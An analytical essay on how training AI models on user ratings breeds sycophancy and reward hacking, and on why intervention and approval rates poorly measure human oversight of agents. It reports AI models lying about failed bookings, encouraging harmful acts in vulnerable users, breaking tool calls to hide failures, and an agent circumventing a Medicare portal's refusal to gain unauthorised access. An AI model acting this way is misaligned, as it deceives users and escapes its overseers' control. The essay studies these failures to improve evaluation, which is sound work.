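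It matters what users think they are getting. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who asks for an impartial opinion and gets flattery has been misled, unlike someone who knowingly seeks comfort and gets it. The participants who chose the sycophantic AI because it understood them best may have been closer to knowingly seeking comfort. Asking people what they want before a conversation, and what they think they received afterwards, would help separate the two cases. Researchers could also tell users that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone and see whether they still choose it.

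Researchers could also ask again after a few weeks, when users know whether the advice worked. If users still stand by their decision to defer, that is evidence the decision served them. This test fails for people who have adopted false beliefs, since many of those in the Claude data continued to approve, so someone would have to check their beliefs against the facts. In a quarrel, researchers would also need to hear from the other person.

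A randomised comparison with neutral advice can show whether comforting advice harms users. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between the sycophantic and neutral AIs in users' emotional well-being or intellectual humility, and the main harm it detected was the small drop in social satisfaction. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and an average across ordinary participants could hide serious harm to a few. In the week of Claude conversations that Anthropic examined, roughly 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

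## What happens when ratings train a model or decide its release

The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. The law explains why ratings that track quality in ordinary use can stop tracking it once developers use them to train a model or decide its release.

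Suppose ratings of an assistant's ordinary answers correlate with their quality at 0.80, but one answer in 1,000 flatters the user so heavily that its rating is three standard deviations above average while its quality is two below. Including these answers lowers the correlation only to 0.79, so a company that checked its ratings against expert grades would not notice the problem.

The company then trains on the ratings in a simple way. The model writes four answers to each prompt, the company keeps the one with the highest rating, and the model learns to write more like it. A flattering answer nearly always wins if there is one among the four. If *f* is the share of flattering answers at the start, and the model reproduces the winners in the same proportions each time, the share after *k* rounds is about

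$$f_k = 1 - (1 - f)^{4^k}$$

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 64% | 98% |

Real training is less direct, because companies usually combine ratings with other scores and penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point. This penalty slows the increase in flattery, but the other scores stop it only if flattery lowers them.

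### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta trained models for its Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

They chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them tended to stay. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep users, since people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

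The researchers then trained a reward model on one million examples. They added hearted messages until these made up 10% of the data, because at the natural rate there would have been only about a thousand. The reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the chance that the chatbot's reply would get a heart. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, even though most satisfied users never leave one. Given one reply of each kind, the reward model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time.

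Han and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted live behaviour by scoring ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had seen in A/B tests. Even allowing for the small number of versions, a cautious estimate of the correlation is about 0.80 or more. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once it did.

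For that, they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model, which predicted trained annotators' choices, and 0.3 to a safety reward model. As in the example above, the model wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

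| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions in live use | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with an interval from under 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though many came from the same people.

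The size of the losses is also hard to judge. Han and colleagues report the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but a percentage means little for a score with no natural zero. If the scores follow the usual formula for reward models, annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version in about 56% of comparisons, and to the moderate one in about 52%. Safety violations rose by more than a tenth in both, though the paper gives no margin of error for them. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

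Han and colleagues had generally found that hearts and helpfulness rose together, yet putting more weight on hearts made the model less helpful. Goodhart's law would predict this. Their explanation is that a model can learn only so much in a fixed amount of training, so more weight on hearts leaves less room to learn everything else. Both explanations may be true, and results from the three versions of the model aren't enough to tell them apart.

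### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The farewells are clearer evidence. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A farewell had been a sign that a conversation went well, but in training the model could raise its score just by saying goodbye. The aggressive version began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. In another example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting.

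Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the use of "bye" also nearly tripled in the moderate version, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version seems to have learned the same behavior to a lesser degree, which people reading its answers didn't notice.

Part of the reason may be how Meta combined the three scores. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so on the heart prompts, training seems to have picked whichever answer was most likely to get a heart, and nothing penalised a useless farewell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That would permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

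The reward model continued to predict hearts. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, roughly in line with the hearts that users gave. Predicting hearts more accurately wouldn't have helped, because hearts had stopped being a reliable sign of a useful conversation.

The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when the chatbot turns them down. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to handle them instead. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone matters but users may also be easily swayed.

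### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

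*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

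The A/B test result was weaker support for the update than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and also used them as one of the measures in the test. When a test measures a signal used in training, it can confirm that training raised that signal, but it can't show whether the model raised it by being useful or by flattering people.

OpenAI also had its staff try the model. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, and a member told the reporters that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding.

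OpenAI's release process had no formal test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and an assistant that praises a bad business plan would pass them. The company therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few people's impressions, and it decided to launch.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

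The previous version, released in late March, also had the problem. Sam Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test usually compares a candidate with the version already in use, so it can't reveal that both flatter too much. If a company picks the best-liked candidate at every update, each release works like a round of selection in the earlier example.

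The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a single cause, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would show how much difference the reward made. The episode is therefore strong evidence that ratings can favour a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that training on ratings made the model sycophantic.

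### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and flaws in personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

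Tracking users for longer would catch some failures, such as advice that they come to regret. It might not have caught the problems with HH, whose users were more likely to return each day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI worked on with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but either way frequent use is a poor sign that someone is doing well.

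By August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, though it didn't explain how. It also said it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy. The company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a training reward. On a fixed set of test prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

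If OpenAI had judged the answers in its April test the same way as that sample, it would probably have seen the problem, whatever users thought of the model. But a sycophancy score can also become a bad target. If the grader that produced the reward resembled the one that judged the results, the model might have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader recognised. Sycophancy fell enough in real use that this seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but an independent human check would be more convincing. User preferences still helped train part of GPT-5, the component that decides which model answers a question, along with measured correctness and how often users switched models.

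Pressure to please users can come from management as well as from a training reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has added to its release checks since then. In 2025 it said its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship model, includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor. OpenAI now requires models of this kind to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

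### Models that treat vulnerable users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what training on thumbs ratings might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, and the researchers retrained Llama on those ratings over several rounds.

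Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error but couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.

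It is unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model still learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or depended on the chatbot. This worked even without any statement that a user was gullible, as long as the two groups differed in some way.

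Even a small group of users who approve harmful advice can change which model earns the highest ratings. Suppose 98% of users approve good advice 80% of the time and never approve harmful advice, while the other 2% approve good advice 20% of the time and harmful advice always. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 78.8% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful advice earns 2%. A model that gives harmful advice only to the 2% and good advice to everyone else earns 80.4%. The gain is only 1.6 percentage points, but the ratings include no penalty for the harmful advice that produces it.

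An average would hardly reveal the harm. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference in scores disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. Real groups at risk can be even smaller. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at about 560,000 people.

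Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the public tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

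These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely it is in a real product. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. Their main training also had no separate reward for honesty or safety, whereas Meta and OpenAI use several rewards at once. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Llama.

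### Cursor's training on live use

Meta trained its model in occasional runs, whereas Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, watches how users respond, converts their behaviour into rewards and retrains. It runs a set of coding tests on each new version and can release one every five hours.

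In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users of a coding tool can run the code it writes, so these signals should reflect quality better than heart reactions do.

Even so, the model learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose it would succeed at 80 tasks in 100 and fail at 20. If it breaks the call on 10 of the failures, its recorded success rate rises from 80% to 89%, although users get no more working code. This is selection bias again, but here the model's own behaviour determines which cases are missing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

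Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

An acceptance rate can improve in the same way. Cursor had earlier used live training on Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Developers probably welcomed having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the higher rate doesn't mean Tab gave them more usable code.

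Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. That applies to faults users notice, but not to hidden security flaws. Cursor discovered even the missing edits because it was tracking how often the model edited.

### The case for training on user feedback

The usual alternative is to train on the judgments of paid annotators, but these are proxies too. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the product. An annotator can judge whether a recipe is clear but doesn't know whom the user is cooking for. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

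Annotators can also reward too much caution. Meta's moderate version wrongly refused slightly fewer requests than the baseline, but the paper doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. The moderate version also committed more safety violations, so it may have become more willing to answer any request. Still, if users dislike needless refusals, their ratings are a reasonable way to find them.

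Annotators' judgments can also be gamed. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, paid evaluators approved more of the model's wrong answers after it had been trained. Williams and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to annotators. The important difference is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. With users, it often has the whole conversation and sometimes a memory of earlier ones.

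In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's testers sensed the problem before launch, but user complaints made it obvious within two days. The episode therefore isn't clear evidence for trusting experts over users either. In their complaints, users could describe what was wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or a return visit.

Companies can also balance several objectives, as Meta did. Its moderate version gained hearts for a small loss of helpfulness, and a company might reasonably accept that trade. But if a company adds up weighted scores, a large enough gain in hearts can outweigh a loss of safety. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of safety violations, prevents this. Neither method protects against a harm that no score measures, such as sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

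Ratings also do less damage as a minimum requirement than as a score to maximise. A company could reject any version that users clearly like less than the current one, then choose among the rest on other grounds. HH would have met that requirement, but its higher ratings wouldn't have been weighed against the testers' doubts.

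## What an intervention rate counts when people supervise AI agents

When an AI agent edits files or shops online for someone, its operator can count how often people step in, but the result depends on which events are included. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete old test data. She could stop the agent while it works (an interruption), say no when it asks to run a command (a refused approval), tell it afterwards that it deleted the wrong table (a correction), or delete the data herself (a takeover). The agent might also pause to ask which table she means.

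A developer usually corrects an agent after it makes an error. Refusing an approval may prevent an error, and taking over may only mean that the developer could do the job faster. If the agent starts asking before it deletes anything, the number of questions will rise and the number of corrections may fall. A count that combines questions and corrections could stay flat while the agent becomes safer.

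An intervention rate can change tenfold depending on what it counts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An operator could therefore report an intervention rate of 4.5% for these sessions by counting only interruptions, or about 50% by including pushback. A language model classified the messages, and developers who agree to publish their sessions may not be typical.

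How often an agent asks for human help can depend on a setting. The AI guard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* calls in a person when its confidence is below a threshold, for example 0.5 in standard mode and 0.7 in cautious mode. A decision made with a confidence of 0.6 would go ahead in standard mode but become an intervention in cautious mode. The guard also switches to a stricter mode after a person steps in, so one intervention can lead to several more.

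### Interventions per turn, session and action

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn starts with the user's message and includes everything the agent does before it stops. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session had about four turns, and each message led to about ten actions on average. At those figures, 5 interruptions per 100 turns equal 20 per 100 sessions or 0.5 per 100 actions.

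Sessions also differ in length. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied sent an average of about 13 messages per session, so interrupting 4.5% of turns comes to about 57 interruptions per 100 sessions. An operator that compared products by session would think these developers had far more trouble than Anthropic's new users, although the rates per turn are almost the same.

The denominator can even reverse a comparison. Anthropic found that a message from a novice set off about 5 actions and a message from an expert about 12. Suppose that new users work like these novices and experienced users like these experts:

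| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
| Actions per turn | 5 | 12 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Experienced users interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. The table is only an illustration, because Anthropic defined novices by how well they seemed to understand the task and new users by their number of sessions.

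### How a falling rate can hide more errors

Even with a fixed definition and denominator, an intervention rate combines the agent's errors with the supervisor's attention. Let *e* be the share of turns in which the agent makes an error, and *d* the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and acts on. Let *f* be the share of error-free turns in which the supervisor steps in anyway. The supervisor intervenes in *e* × *d* of all turns because of an error, and in (1 − *e*) × *f* without one. The intervention rate *I* is therefore

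$$I = e\,d + (1-e)\,f \qquad \text{errors let through} = e\,(1-d)$$

Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of turns and the supervisor catches 60% of them. If *f* is 3% throughout, the intervention rate can fall for several reasons:

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Intervention rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Supervisor pays less attention | 10% | 20% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
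| Agent improves | 3% | 60% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Agent improves and supervisor pays less attention | 5% | 20% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

An operator that sees the intervention rate fall from 8.7% to 4.7% can't tell whether the number of errors that get through has doubled or fallen by more than two thirds. In the last row, interventions have more than halved, but as many errors get through as before.

The formula also shows that the intervention rate can respond weakly to errors. If the error rate rises by Δ*e*, the intervention rate rises by only Δ*e* × (*d* − *f*). Ten more errors per 100 turns lead to 5.7 more interventions when *d* is 60%, but only 1.7 when *d* is 20%. If supervisors step in equally often with and without an error, the intervention rate doesn't change with the error rate at all. To interpret the intervention rate, an operator needs a separate estimate of *d*, for instance from errors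 planted deliberately.

### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

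The product's default settings could produce some of this pattern, because users who keep manual approval can refuse an action instead of interrupting. If users interrupted in 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others, an increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of turns would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but a narrower one could explain part of it. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show how much.

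The intervention rate could also rise because users learn to catch more errors or because they take on harder tasks, and these have opposite implications for safety. Suppose the error rate is 10% and *f* is 3%, as before. An intervention rate of 5% then means that users catch 23% of errors. If they learn to catch 63%, the intervention rate rises to 9%, and the share of turns with an uncaught error falls from 7.7% to 3.7%. If they still catch 23% but take on harder tasks, where the agent makes an error in 30% of turns, the intervention rate also rises to 9%, but the share of turns with an uncaught error rises to 23%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and it found more interruptions on complex work.

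Some people who had bad results will have stopped using the product before they became experienced users. Others give up on a session instead of correcting the agent, which lowers the intervention rate. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

The higher interruption rate among experienced users is some evidence against a general decline in vigilance, since people who had stopped watching couldn't interrupt. Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users keep watching is reasonable. But the data don't show how many dangerous errors these users catch, and users who notice that an agent is slow or has misunderstood the request may still miss a security flaw.

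### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for these pauses. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

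Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Baumann and colleagues report that agents in their sessions rarely stopped to ask. The two studies covered different users, products and periods, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

The agent also has to recognise that something is uncertain before it will ask a question. If it confidently mistakes another table for the test data, it has no reason to ask. An operator that reports only human interruptions would miss some useful pauses in which the agent asks a question, but rewarding frequent questions could produce an agent that asks about everything.

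### Fewer interventions on companies' own projects

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff got better results while needing to step in less often.

Better models and more experienced users probably explain part of both trends. But Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it succeeded. If the user and the model judging the session both miss a hidden defect, the session counts as a success and the defect prompts no intervention. The two trends also cover different work, since the intervention figure is an average per session and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Shorter sessions could also lower the average, even if staff intervened just as often per turn.

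OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The share tends to be higher for long tasks because they give people more chances to step in. If the chance of an intervention is 11% for each hour the work would take a person, about 50% of six-hour tasks will involve one, compared with 11% of one-hour tasks. The figure also covers only successes, so it leaves out failures that a person might have prevented by stepping in, which matter most for judging whether people supervise well. OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that agents still need considerable steering, and it supports that more modest claim.

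### Stepping in when nothing has gone wrong

Many interventions don't follow an error. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had received enough help in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed their requirements in 5%. These last three groups, about a fifth of all interruptions, give little evidence of whether the agent made a mistake. The largest group also includes users adding facts that the agent had no access to.

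*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how people intervene when an agent uses websites. Twenty people each worked with the same agent on 10 set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and 10 tasks of their own. Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong item or got stuck in a loop, and also when they realised they had left something out of the request. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might specify a brand only after seeing what it chose. Others took over before anything went wrong, to prevent a mistake they had seen in an earlier attempt.

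The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they supervised:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did much of the work.
- Collaborative users made brief interventions and returned control to the agent.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

These groups are tentative, because the researchers decided in advance that there would be four and had only 20 people to sort into them. But everyone used the same agent and half of the tasks were identical, so the differences must have come largely from the users. If a company's new product attracts more hands-off users, its intervention rate will fall even if the agent is no better.

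Guo and colleagues also distinguish how often people intervene from how much work they do. If a user takes over once and makes ten clicks, the frequency measure counts one intervention and the intensity measure counts ten human steps. A user who takes over can therefore intervene rarely while doing the hardest part of the task.

They then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask at the right moment. In a test with users, agents with this ability scored 36.8% higher for usefulness. But the models learned from when people intervened, so errors that nobody noticed would have appeared in the training data as moments when the agent should continue.

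### Approving almost everything

Users rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% by August 2026. Users could be right to approve so often, since most commands are routine. If 99% of prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them.

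Anthropic suspects that many users approve out of habit, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The comparison gives some support to this suspicion, but users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of doing the work.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

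A decline like this would barely change the refusal rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is dangerous and users refuse 3% of all prompts. If detection falls from 17% to 5%, users refuse 50 dangerous commands in a million prompts instead of 170. Total refusals fall by only 120 out of about 30,000, but users approve 950 dangerous commands instead of 830.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic was also arguing for a switch to auto mode, which uses a model to check actions instead of asking the user and blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode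 still let 11% through.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Since it removes most permission prompts, users will refuse fewer of them whether or not the agent's error rate changes. Comparing refusals before and after the change would be almost useless for measuring safety. Many users had already removed prompts themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 43% of active users of the command-line version had rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code.

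*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as trust, finding that they may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking could treat a tired user's clicks as standing permission.

Careful users can also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a setup script but not show that the script deletes files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval works.

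### Why people miss errors in reliable systems

Researchers studied this problem in aviation and other automated work long before AI agents. They call a person complacent when they monitor an automated system less than they should and performance suffers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a review of this research, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

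According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch, and operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. If supervisors of AI agents behave similarly, *d* will fall as *e* falls, as in the last row of the earlier table.

People supervising an agent often have other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and anticipating its consequences. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one interview participant described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked.

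Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people supervise a coding agent on Python tasks. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that caused a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Many made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. They were active throughout, so counting their clicks and messages would have overstated how well they supervised.

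*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that participants who read a detailed record of the steps taken by an agent operating a computer still missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster, so part of the problem is how the agent presents its work.

Because users catch fewer silent errors than visible ones, the intervention rate can fall much faster than the rate of errors they let through. Suppose 5% of turns contain a visible error and 5% a silent one, and users catch 90% of the visible errors and 30% of the silent ones. With *f* at 3%, the intervention rate is 8.7%, and users let errors through in 4% of turns. If a new version cuts visible errors to 1% and leaves silent ones unchanged, the intervention rate falls by 40%, to 5.2%, but the errors let through fall by only a tenth, to 3.6%. The average number of interventions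 by Anthropic's staff fell by a similar proportion, 39%, but silent errors may have fallen about as much or hardly at all.

*SWE-chat* suggests that acceptance and safety can diverge. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually everything, compared with 55.9% where they shared the writing with it. But the agent-written commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automated scanner. Baumann and colleagues say developers may have kept more code because it was better or because they scrutinized it less. The scanner's results make less scrutiny more plausible, though the projects may have differed and a scanner can flag code that isn't exploitable.

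### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

People don't intervene when they don't see an error. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending. When the portal refused a request for information, the agent found a way around the restriction.

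According to emails tabled in Australia's parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent used the server's public interface to make it carry out instructions, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

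The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. For nearly eight weeks, a count of human interventions in response to this error would have been zero. That count would have been accurate, but it would have given no evidence of whether the agent had stayed within its limits.

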